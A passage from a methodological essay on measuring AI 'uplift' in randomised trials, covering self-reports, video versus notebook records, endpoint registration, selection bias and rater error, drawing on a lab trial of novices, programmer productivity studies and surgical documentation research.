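The same doubt applies to the reanalysis of the DNA task, since a participant could have pasted in one plan and then followed another. The material requests provide a partial check, because a participant presumably had to request a fragment before using it.

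It would be better to prevent the problem by giving participants one page for the plan, which locks when they start work, and another for what they did, with spaces for the tube code, the dial setting and the time. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, argues that scientists should keep a short record, as they work, of the choices that AI shaped. For the dye, "300 microlitres, from the chatbot, checked by hand" would be enough. Writing such lines may prompt people to check their arithmetic, so the internet arm should keep the same record, listing the web page they used instead of the chatbot.

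### What Active Site's participants reported

Some of Active Site's results depend on participants' own reports. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, more people completed the step in the AI arm. The first step in each task was the participant reporting that they had started. "Started" could mean touching a tube or just reading about the task. Someone whose chatbot has produced a plan may feel that they have started, which would raise the AI arm's figures without any extra bench work.

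Another six of the 22 steps depend on material requests, and three of those six check whether participants requested the correct materials. The reanalysis shows that this check was too easy to pass in the DNA task. The remaining 12 steps rely on samples or data that participants submitted, so they are harder to pass just by being optimistic about one's own work.

The figures on AI use by the internet arm are also self-reports. Of the four people who admitted using AI, two said they had used it once and two occasionally, meaning in no more than a quarter of sessions. If the seven who gave no answer had all used it too, the total would be 11, or 14% of the arm. Others may have hidden their AI use for fear of losing the bonus for completing the study. The monitoring software covered only the study's devices, so it could not rule out AI use on others.

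Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants in the AI arm came to see the chatbots as less helpful, while those in the internet arm became more convinced that chatbots would have helped. Both arms reported similar effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the change to the models' limitations, not to the difficulty of the tasks.

That interpretation fits the bad advice in the transcripts. But neither the AI arm nor the internet arm could observe the effect it was rating, because no participant saw how they would have done in the other arm. The AI arm had somewhat higher success rates in four of the five tasks, even as its members lost faith in the tool. They also spent more time with chatbots than with any single website, yet most often named YouTube as helpful.

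### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

A programming trial shows how wrong people can be about AI's effect on their own work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI.

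| Effect of allowing AI | Change in time per task |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast beforehand | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The programmers were much better at reporting the time they spent on a task, and the measured result depends on those reports. Becker and colleagues checked the result by using the length of the screen recordings instead, and got a slowdown of 25%, against 24% from the reported times for the same tasks. The agreement may partly result from the choice of tasks. In their analysis of how programmers spent their time, the team dropped tasks whose recorded and reported times differed by more than 20%. If the check left out the same tasks, the two figures were bound to be close.

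People can time a task, but they can't observe how long it would have taken without AI, and they need both times to answer a survey question like "did the AI help?" The programmers were wrong about AI's overall effect but could tell which tasks suited it, since it didn't slow them down on the tasks where they had expected it to help most.

The recordings also showed programmers using AI in three of 54 tasks in which it was forbidden, at least once apparently by accident. That is about 6% of tasks, which is not directly comparable with the 5% of people in Active Site's internet arm who admitted using AI, because each person has many chances to break the rule. If everyone in a 39-session trial had a 6% chance of breaking it in each session, about 91% of them would do so at least once.

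A single wrong answer on a questionnaire can also change a result. The one programmer who reported more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, the main AI tool, seemed to work about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second programmer corrected their answer to over 100 hours. Adding that programmer's tasks reduced the estimated speedup for experienced users to roughly zero.

METR, the organisation behind the first trial, began a second in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten who had taken part before needed an estimated 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits needed 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because some programmers refused to join so that they wouldn't have to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks for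 the same reason. The second trial also paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which probably made people choosier.

Reported times became less reliable as well. Programmers who gave work to an AI agent often switched to something else while they waited, and then struggled to say how long each task had taken. Laboratory work has always had this problem, because cells grow and reactions run while people do other things. Active Site's participants worked on several tasks in parallel, so their own estimates of time per task would have been unreliable, and a camera and the instruments' clocks would measure it better.

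Surveys continue to produce much larger figures. In a survey published in May 2026 (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when AI was slowing down the programmers in the first trial. The survey respondents were different people, and they were estimating value rather than speed, but the contrast is a reason for caution. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they had the trial's results in mind. AI has improved so much since early 2025 that large gains are plausible now, but a survey can't establish how large they are.

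### Surgeons' notes and self-ratings

After an operation, a surgeon writes or dictates a report, much like a notebook entry made at the end of a session. Several studies have counted how many of an operation's key steps the report and the video each document adequately.

| Operation | Written report | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Keyhole surgery for bowel cancer | 52.5% | 78.5% |
| Thyroid removal | 54.5% | 83.9% |
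| Gallbladder removal | 78% | 92.3% |

The first row is from Becker's ASC's *Video, audio colonoscopy recordings improve quality over audio documentation*, a news summary of a Dutch study of 113 patients who had bowel surgery, not colonoscopies as the title suggests. Combining the written report with video raised the figure to 85.1%. The other rows are from *Video Documentation in Thyroidectomy and an Evaluation of Operative Notes*, which reports its own data on thyroid operations and cites a study of 79 gallbladder removals. In the bowel study, the written reports came from a separate control group, so the surgeons or patients may have differed. Asking surgeons to film each step may also have reminded them to perform it.

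These figures measure completeness, not accuracy, since a report can mention every step and get several wrong. *Operative notes do not reflect reality in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* made the more useful comparison by checking notes against recordings of the same gallbladder operations, and its title states its conclusion.

Reports made during the work are not always more complete than those written afterwards. In *A comparison between real-time intraoperative voice dictation and the operative report*, surgeons dictated the essential steps of 79 gallbladder removals as they operated, then wrote the usual report. Dictation was better for the delicate step of freeing the duct and artery all the way round (61.0% against 32.5%). The written report was better for cutting the duct (100% against 77.9%) and for detaching the gallbladder from the liver (98.7% against 68.8%). Overall, the two did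 not differ significantly. Surgeons may routinely mention cutting the duct when they write the report because every gallbladder removal includes it. A novice's notebook could contain "mixed each tube" for the same reason, whether or not the novice did it.

Speech can also explain the actions shown on video. *Association of Video Completed by Audio in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2020) added sound to surgical video to capture surgeons' reasons. Participants in an uplift trial could talk through their work too, although explaining each step might make them more careful.

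Errors can be missing from notes for reasons other than poor memory. In *Differences Between Attendings' and Residents' Operative Notes for Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, Wauben, Goossens and Lange (2013) sent senior surgeons and trainees footage of three gallbladder removals and asked them to write the operative notes. The trainees described more items than the senior surgeons, but everyone's notes lacked information about complications. The writers could refer to the footage, so they may not have thought that complications belonged in the notes. A trial's notebook should therefore include a direct question about anything that went wrong.

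Resuscitations also resemble bench work, because one team member often keeps the record while the others work. Hospitals that have compared these records with video have generally found missing actions and wrong times. If trained staff can't keep up during a busy procedure, a novice who is recording while pipetting probably won't either.

Participants can also rate their own skill. Balvardi found that surgical trainees' ratings of their own videos correlated with the supervising surgeon's ratings, but not significantly with how far that surgeon would trust the trainee to operate or with how long the operation took. The trainees may also have overrated themselves, which a correlation wouldn't show. Novices rating an attempt from memory would have less information than trainees who had watched their videos, and they may not know what good pipetting looks like.

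### Which errors participants can report

Studies often treat video as the reference for judging other records. One study, summarized on the patient-safety site PSL Hub, checked surgeons' reports and AI-written reports against experts' review of the raw footage. The dye attempt coded earlier, with its seven errors, shows what checking self-reports against video can reveal.

| Error on the video | Notebook | Plate reader | Participant's report |
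|---|---|---|---|
| Tube 2 left unmixed | No sign | Low reading | Missing |
| Bubble at tube 5, corrected | Perhaps a note | No sign | Likely |
| 350 microlitres in tubes 7, 8 and 9 (three errors) | Shows 350 | High readings | Missing |
| Dial misread at tube 10, corrected | No sign | No sign | Likely |
| Tip touched the bench at tube 12 | No sign | No sign | Probably missing |

The participant would report two of the seven errors, or 29%. They corrected both, and would report none of the four that changed a reading. This pattern should be common because people have to notice an error before they can correct it, so the errors that remain are often the ones they missed. The participant could not have reported the volume in tubes 7 to 9 because they believed that 350 was right. A rater can find that error by comparing the notebook entry with the reference protocol.

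Researchers should ask participants about errors before giving out results, because a participant who learns from the plate reader that tubes 7 to 9 are too strong may work out why. They should ask again afterwards if they want to know what participants learned from the results.

The share of errors that people report is the share they notice multiplied by the share of those that they are willing to disclose. If a chatbot helps people to notice their errors, self-reports can make the AI arm look worse when it is better:

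| | Internet arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on video | 100 | 80 |
| Errors noticed | 30 | 40 |
| Errors reported (80% of those noticed) | 24 | 32 |

In this invented example, the AI arm made a fifth fewer errors but reported a third more.

### When the video is wrong

Video should not be the reference for everything. In *Imaging for Quality Control*, a pilot study of bowel-cancer surgery, video adequately showed whether the surgeon had inspected the liver in 93% of cases, compared with 31% for earlier patients' written notes. But the notes were better for the control of blood vessels (adequate in 73% of cases, against 40% for video). Although the pilot had only 15 filmed operations, the difference was statistically significant.

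Recordings also fail for technical reasons. Becker and colleagues labelled 128 screen recordings but dropped 54 of them from their main analysis of how programmers spent their time, because of broken footage, a mismatch with the reported time, or forbidden AI use. Screens are easier to record than benches, so a laboratory trial should plan for losses.

Suppose that raters find 70 errors in the video of ten dye attempts, while the participants report 25, of which 20 match. If the video is the reference, the participants reported 29% of their errors and made five false reports. But one of those five might be "took the wrong bottle from the fridge", which the video would miss if the fridge was out of the frame. If the notebooks or the balance confirm four of the five and the fifth stays unresolved, there were at least 74 errors. The raters then found at most 95% of them, and the participants'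 24 confirmed reports cover at most 32%.

### Settling conflicts between records

Before the trial, the team should decide which record takes priority for each kind of fact, because no single ranking suits them all. For example, video is good evidence of whether someone mixed a tube but poor evidence of why they didn't.

| What the team wants to know | Use first | Use next |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a step happened | Video | Notebook entry typed at the time |
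| How much liquid went in | Balance | Dial on video, then notebook |
| Which material went in | Tube code on video | Notebook, checked against the requests |
| When it happened | Video or instrument file | Edit history |
| What advice was available | Chat or search log | The participant's decision record |
| What the participant intended | Plan written beforehand | Interview |
| AI use outside the sessions | Self-report | Usually nothing |

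For each fact, the rater uses the first record that could have shown it. Missing evidence counts against a step only if the record would have captured that step. Suppose a notebook entry reads "mixed all 15 tubes". The video shows that the participant did not mix tube 2, which stayed in full view until they moved on, so the rater codes the step as omitted. At tube 11, a hand blocks the view for six seconds. If the notebook's edit history shows that the participant typed "mixed 11" a minute later, the rater accepts that entry. If the only evidence is a procedure pasted in before work began, the rater codes the step as unresolved.

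Self-reports of AI use need a different rule because there is often nothing to check them against. An admission is more credible than a denial, since people have little reason to confess to something they didn't do. The team should count admissions as breaches of the trial rules, treat missing answers as unknown, and check whether the result would still hold if all the unknowns were breaches.

The person who resolves conflicts between the sources should be blinded to trial arm, as the raters are, so someone else has to remove mentions of the chatbot from the notebooks first. The team should also check the internet arm's search logs as thoroughly as the AI arm's chat logs, or it will find more errors in the AI arm just because it looked harder there.

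The team should keep every original entry and publish the number of conflicts, which record it accepted in each, and how many steps stayed unresolved. It can then calculate error rates twice, once counting every unresolved step as an error and once counting none. Suppose an attempt has 90 steps and five errors, and only tubes 2 and 11 are in doubt. If tube 2 turns out to be an omission and tube 11 stays unresolved, the error rate is either six or seven in 90.

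## Using the scores to compare the trial's arms

Once a team has settled the conflicts between its records, it has an error rate for every attempt that the raters scored. It still has to choose an endpoint, the measurement used to compare the trial's arms. The team could compare first attempts or last attempts, all errors or only uncorrected ones, and any of the eight error codes. Comparing the arms on each code, for both first and last attempts, would make 16 comparisons. If AI had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 56% chance that at least one reached P < 0.05.

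### Fixing the endpoint in advance

The usual protection is to register the endpoint publicly before the trial starts. For the dye task, the entry might look like this:

| Decision | Possible choice |
|---|---|
| Steps | The 90 steps of the reference protocol |
| Score | Uncorrected errors per step, judged from the recording alone |
| Attempt | Each participant's first |
| Missing footage | Score the visible steps if at least 80% are visible; otherwise treat the attempt as missing |
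| People who never attempt the task | Leave them out of the error rate, but include them in a separate score of how far everyone got |
| Comparison | Difference between the arms' average rates, with a 95% confidence interval, keeping everyone in the arm they were assigned to |

The score counts uncorrected errors, whether or not they changed a result, because only the plate reader data can show which ones did. The attempt coded earlier had five uncorrected errors in 90 steps, or 5.6%.

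When footage is lost, a second calculation should check whether the missing attempts could have reversed the result. Suppose each arm has 75 first attempts and loses five recordings, and the remaining attempts average 14% errors in the internet arm and 9% in the AI arm. If the lost attempts had no errors in the internet arm and 30% in the AI arm, the gap would shrink from 5 percentage points to 2.7. If those rates were swapped, the gap would grow to 6.7. The AI arm does better in both cases, so the lost attempts could have reversed the result only if their error rates were even more extreme.

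*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends registering the scoring criteria as well. If a team has to change a measure during the trial, it should report results for both the original and the revised version. For new claims about AI, the paper recommends a threshold of P < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. It also recommends planning for a modest effect, a difference of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations between the arms' averages. For an 80% chance of detecting such an effect at that threshold, a trial would need roughly 170 to 300 people per arm, compared with about 77 at Active Site.

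Active Site registered its outcomes before participants started work but still had to make changes. Hong and colleagues added the easier dye milestone on day 2. After the trial ended, they cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of the original, because participants had received too little material to reach it. They also replaced their planned statistical test, which doesn't work well when successes are rare. They made all these changes before learning who was in which arm, so they couldn't have chosen the changes to favour the AI.

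The results for growing cells show how much a P value can depend on which participants a team counts. Among all 153 participants, the AI arm's advantage had a P value of 0.059. Among the 128 who met the attendance requirement, success was 80% with AI and 63% without, and the P value was 0.025. A team that hadn't committed to counting everyone could have reported the second comparison as its main result. Attendance also happens after assignment, so the people who kept coming in one arm may differ from those who kept coming in the other.

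### Active Site's ladder of steps

Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also measured partial progress, using the 22 steps described earlier. The steps form a ladder for each task, and the team recorded the highest one that each participant reached. The ladder for the DNA task had seven:

1. Reported starting the task
2. Requested materials
3. Requested the correct materials
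4. Made DNA and sent it for sequencing
5. Analysed the sequence and submitted it for assessment
6. Had at least one of the two DNA products correct or nearly correct
7. Had both products fully correct

The AI arm was ahead at every one of the 22 steps except the last step of the DNA task. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's summary for general readers, reports that the AI arm was ahead at 16 of 17 steps, with the same exception, but doesn't explain why the counts differ.

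The steps aren't independent, so a count of 21 out of 22 is less decisive than it sounds. Suppose 72 people start a task in one arm and 64 in the other, and half of those remaining drop out at each later step. The first arm will lead by 72 to 64, 36 to 32, 18 to 16 and 9 to 8. It is ahead at all four steps only because more people started in it. At Active Site, the number who started was self-reported.

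The count also depends on which steps the team chose. The registered milestone for virus production was stricter than the corresponding step on the ladder. Ten people reached it in each arm, but the AI arm had one more member, so its rate was very slightly lower (13.0% against 13.2%). Using the registered milestone in the ladder would therefore have added a second exception. However, the milestone would not have worked properly as a step, because nobody should be able to reach a higher step on a ladder without passing the lower ones. In the AI arm, 14 people passed the final test for virus production although only ten reached the milestone, so at least four passed the test without it.

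Hong and colleagues analysed the ladder with an ordinal model, which uses the order of the steps but doesn't assume that they are equally far apart. For each task, the model estimates a single odds ratio:

- odds of reaching a given step or beyond, with AI = odds ratio × odds of the same without AI

With an odds ratio of 1.5, if 50% of the internet arm reached a step, 60% of the AI arm would reach it, and if 10% of the internet arm reached a step, about 14% of the AI arm would. The probability that AI helped people get further, even slightly (an odds ratio above 1), ranged from 81% to 96% across the four tasks. The analysis was exploratory and the same people did all four tasks, so these results don't amount to four separate confirmations.

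The model assumes that AI has the same odds ratio at every step. That fits the DNA task poorly, since the AI arm was ahead at the first six steps and behind at the last. If chatbots help people start a task but not finish it, a single odds ratio for all the steps won't show that difference.

Active Site argues for using smaller steps because differences are easier to detect when about half the participants succeed than when only 6% do. The arithmetic supports this, since a trial with 76 people per arm has about a two-thirds chance of detecting a doubling of the odds at a step that half the internet arm reaches. The chance was 36% for completion of all three core tasks.

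The ladder measures how far people got but not how well they worked. Someone who spoils nine dishes of cells before succeeding with the tenth ends on the same step as someone who succeeds the first time. Error rates from video would distinguish the two, but using them creates another problem.

### Only people who reach a step can make errors there

A participant who never gets as far as pipetting makes no pipetting errors. If AI helps less skilled people get that far, the AI arm may show more errors even if AI made nobody's technique worse.

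Suppose each arm has 100 people, half with steady hands and half with shaky ones. Steady people make an error in 5% of pipetting transfers and shaky people in 20%, and AI has no effect on either rate. But pipetting comes after planning, and AI helps shaky people plan. Everyone who gets through the planning makes 30 transfers.

| | Internet arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Steady people who pipette | 40 | 40 |
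| Shaky people who pipette | 10 | 40 |
| Transfers | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| Errors | 120 | 300 |
| Errors per transfer | 8% | 12.5% |

Participants in the AI arm make two and a half times as many errors as those in the internet arm. Dividing by the number of transfers removes only part of the gap, because the people who pipette in the AI arm are less skilled on average. Even if AI prevented a quarter of each person's pipetting errors, the AI arm's error rate would be 9.4%, still above the internet arm's 8%.

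Selection of this kind seems to happen in real laboratories. At Active Site, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a reasoning test had nearly twice the odds of growing cells successfully, so those who got further were probably not typical of their arm. Prior biology experience made no clear difference. At Los Alamos, three people with ChatGPT and only one without it reached day 3 on their first attempt, so any comparison of day 3 mistakes would have been between three people and one.

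Random assignment makes the whole arms comparable, but not the people in each arm who reach a later step. Rodriguez and colleagues calculated a 41% success rate among people with a workable plan. Even if they calculated the equivalent rate for the internet arm, the difference between the two wouldn't be a randomised comparison.

An ordinal score avoids the problem by including everyone. In the example, the team could give 0 to people who never pipette, 1 to those who pipette with errors in more than 10% of transfers and 2 to those who do better. Another remedy is the segmented task that Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend, in which everyone attempts every part. For the dye, staff would give everyone a correct written plan and fresh materials before the pipetting segment. Applied to the same 200 people, the methods give different answers:

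| Method | Internet arm | AI arm | What the team would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per transfer | 8% | 12.5% | AI makes pipetting worse, which is wrong |
| Average ordinal score | 0.9 | 1.2 | AI helps, which is right, but the score doesn't show whether with planning or pipetting |
| Errors in a segment that everyone attempts | 12.5% | 12.5% | AI has no effect on pipetting, which is right |

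Using segments is the clearest way to measure pipetting, but a segmented trial can't show how many people would have completed the work by themselves, because in real life nobody hands a novice a correct plan halfway through. The Los Alamos pilot didn't fully follow its own recommendation, since nobody who failed a day went on to the next in the same attempt. Active Site used segments in part. It supplied the DNA for the virus task, so people who had failed to make their own could still try the task, but they first had to succeed at growing cells.

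A trial could have both by letting people work freely for most of the time and ending with a segmented test. A short pipetting test before assignment would also help, because the team could then compare the arms separately among steady and shaky people. In the example, that comparison would correctly show no difference. A real test would sort people less accurately, so some of the bias would remain.

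### What rater error costs

Even when the right people are in the comparison, mistakes by raters make a real difference between the arms look smaller. A rater's sensitivity is the share of real errors that the rater marks, and specificity is the share of error-free work that the rater correctly leaves unmarked. If both are the same in each arm:

- apparent difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

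Suppose that 30% of people in the internet arm and 20% in the AI arm leave a tube unmixed. A rater with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 would report 27.5% and 20%. The measured difference would be 7.5 points instead of the true 10, so the trial would need about 70% more people to detect it.

False marks distort the comparison more when errors are rare. If the true error rates are 5% of steps without AI and 3% with it, AI has prevented 40% of errors. The same rater would report 8.75% and 7.25%, a reduction of only 17%. If the team has measured its raters' sensitivity and specificity on staged recordings, it can divide the apparent difference by 0.75 to estimate the true one. The confidence interval widens by the same factor, so the correction doesn't restore the lost precision.

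Random errors in rating-scale scores that are as often too high as too low leave the average difference between the arms unchanged, but they spread the scores out, which makes the difference harder to detect. The required sample size is proportional to 1 ÷ reliability. With a reliability of 0.60, measured within the arms, a trial that would need 100 people per arm with perfectly reliable scores needs 167. Averaging two raters' scores would raise the reliability to 0.75 and reduce that to 133. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests a minimum reliability of 0.70.

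Adding a second rater usually costs less than adding participants. According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or more than $12,000 per participant. Most of that cost was fixed, so an extra participant would have cost less than the average, but rating every first dye attempt a second time would take only about 77 hours.

These calculations assume that raters make the same mistakes in both arms. If they don't, the result can be wrong in either direction. Suppose the true rate of unmixed tubes is 20% in both arms, but raters know which arm they are scoring. If they are lenient towards the AI arm, they might catch 60% of its errors and 80% of the internet arm's. They would then report rates of 16% in the AI arm and 20% in the internet arm, and AI would appear to help. If they instead distrusted chatbots and caught 95% of the AI arm's errors, they would report 23% and 20%, and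 AI would appear to do harm. Recruiting more participants would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Preventing this bias is the main reason to mask the recordings carefully.

### Testing a hypothesis or describing the work

The teams behind the two public trials disagree about whether such a comparison should be the aim. Active Site built its trial around a registered test of one outcome. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies". They argue that people vary too much in aptitude and motivation, that the outcome is too hard to measure, and that most such studies will be too small. They also think that regulators and designers don't yet need a yes-or-no answer and would learn more from a detailed account of how AI changes what people do.

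Their own pilot supports part of this. Nobody would have registered a code in advance for looking for a red button that doesn't exist. But after two attempts, the difference in pass rates was due to one person.

Romero-Severson and colleagues also want outcomes to depend as little as possible on an observer's judgement. They prefer an instrument reading to an observer's note that someone produced "a high yield", but they recommend recording the number and type of mistakes in each segment, which requires an observer. A team can follow both recommendations if it defines each error as a visible event and reports how closely its raters agree.

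Their rule for sample size is less convincing. They suggest that the number of people in the AI arm should be about 1 divided by the chance that a malicious user would give up on the AI after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the arm needs 100 people, which they say suits uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But the chance of giving up isn't the chance of success, and an event with a 1% chance per person has a 37% chance of never happening among 100 people. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 300 people.

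Registering a test in advance helps because it commits people to a forecast that can turn out to be wrong, whereas they can find support for almost anything in a rich description. Before Active Site published, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet arm and 27% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks, and the results were 6.6% and 5.2%. According to METR, the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat, and it gives later trials a baseline for what novices can do without AI.

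Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) agree in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They studied whether AI improves non-experts' written plans for attacks, not their bench work, and experts scored the plans without knowing who had used AI. They argue that having people probe a model for dangerous answers can show that the model can give them, but not whether access to it helps non-experts in general. They add that even a controlled trial is hard to interpret unless someone has said beforehand how large an effect would matter.

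Small samples are a better argument against testing than variation between people, which random assignment is designed to handle. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies and treat the difficulties as problems to solve, for example with shared libraries of standard tasks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI companies' safety tests, recommends a useful minimum, which is to state clearly what an uplift experiment did and didn't have the statistical power to show.

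The two approaches also suit different questions, and one trial can address both. It could register a single process endpoint, such as uncorrected errors per step, and test only that. It would report everything else descriptively, with confidence intervals but no claims of significance. *Principles and Guidelines* similarly recommends collecting interviews, chat logs and recordings of people thinking aloud alongside the registered test. Data from only ten participants, as at Los Alamos, can support only description.

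### Whether process scores predict the assay

A process endpoint is much less useful if the errors it counts don't affect the product. In surgery, ratings are linked to results, but unevenly, and no published study appears to have tested this link for novices doing lab work in an uplift trial.

The dye task would be a good place to start, because it produces 15 readings per attempt. A study could have three parts:

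1. **Stage the errors.** A technician makes each kind of error on purpose in some tubes and not in others, and the plate reader shows how far each error moves the reading.
2. **Score novices.** Raters code first attempts by about 100 people without seeing the readings. The team then compares tubes that have errors with the other tubes from the same attempt. That comparison matters because careful people may both make fewer errors and get better readings for some other reason, such as choosing a better pipette.
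3. **Test the prediction on new people.** The team fixes its formula for predicting readings from errors and applies it to participants who played no part in developing it.

A balance under the tubes would help explain a poor result. If the weights predict the readings but the error codes don't, the raters are missing errors that matter, such as a loose tip.

The team should predict the size of each reading's error as well as whether the attempt passed, because small changes in technique can change the pass rate a lot. If an attempt uses 15 tubes, one spoiled tube is enough to fail it, and each tube has a 5% chance of being spoiled, 46% of attempts will pass. If the chance falls to 2%, 74% will. With 100 people, a correlation of 0.5 between error rates and readings would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.34 to 0.63, which is enough to show a link but not to estimate its strength precisely.

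Even a strong correlation wouldn't prove that AI improves the product whenever it reduces errors. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were known to predict death, but a trial in the late 1980s found that drugs that suppressed them increased deaths. Similarly, a chatbot might reduce total errors by preventing harmless drips, yet make the product worse by giving people wrong volumes. Checking whether larger reductions in errors go with larger improvements in assay results would take several trials that report both, and the answer might differ between tasks. Until such trials exist, the assay should remain the main endpoint, with the error rate registered as a secondary one.
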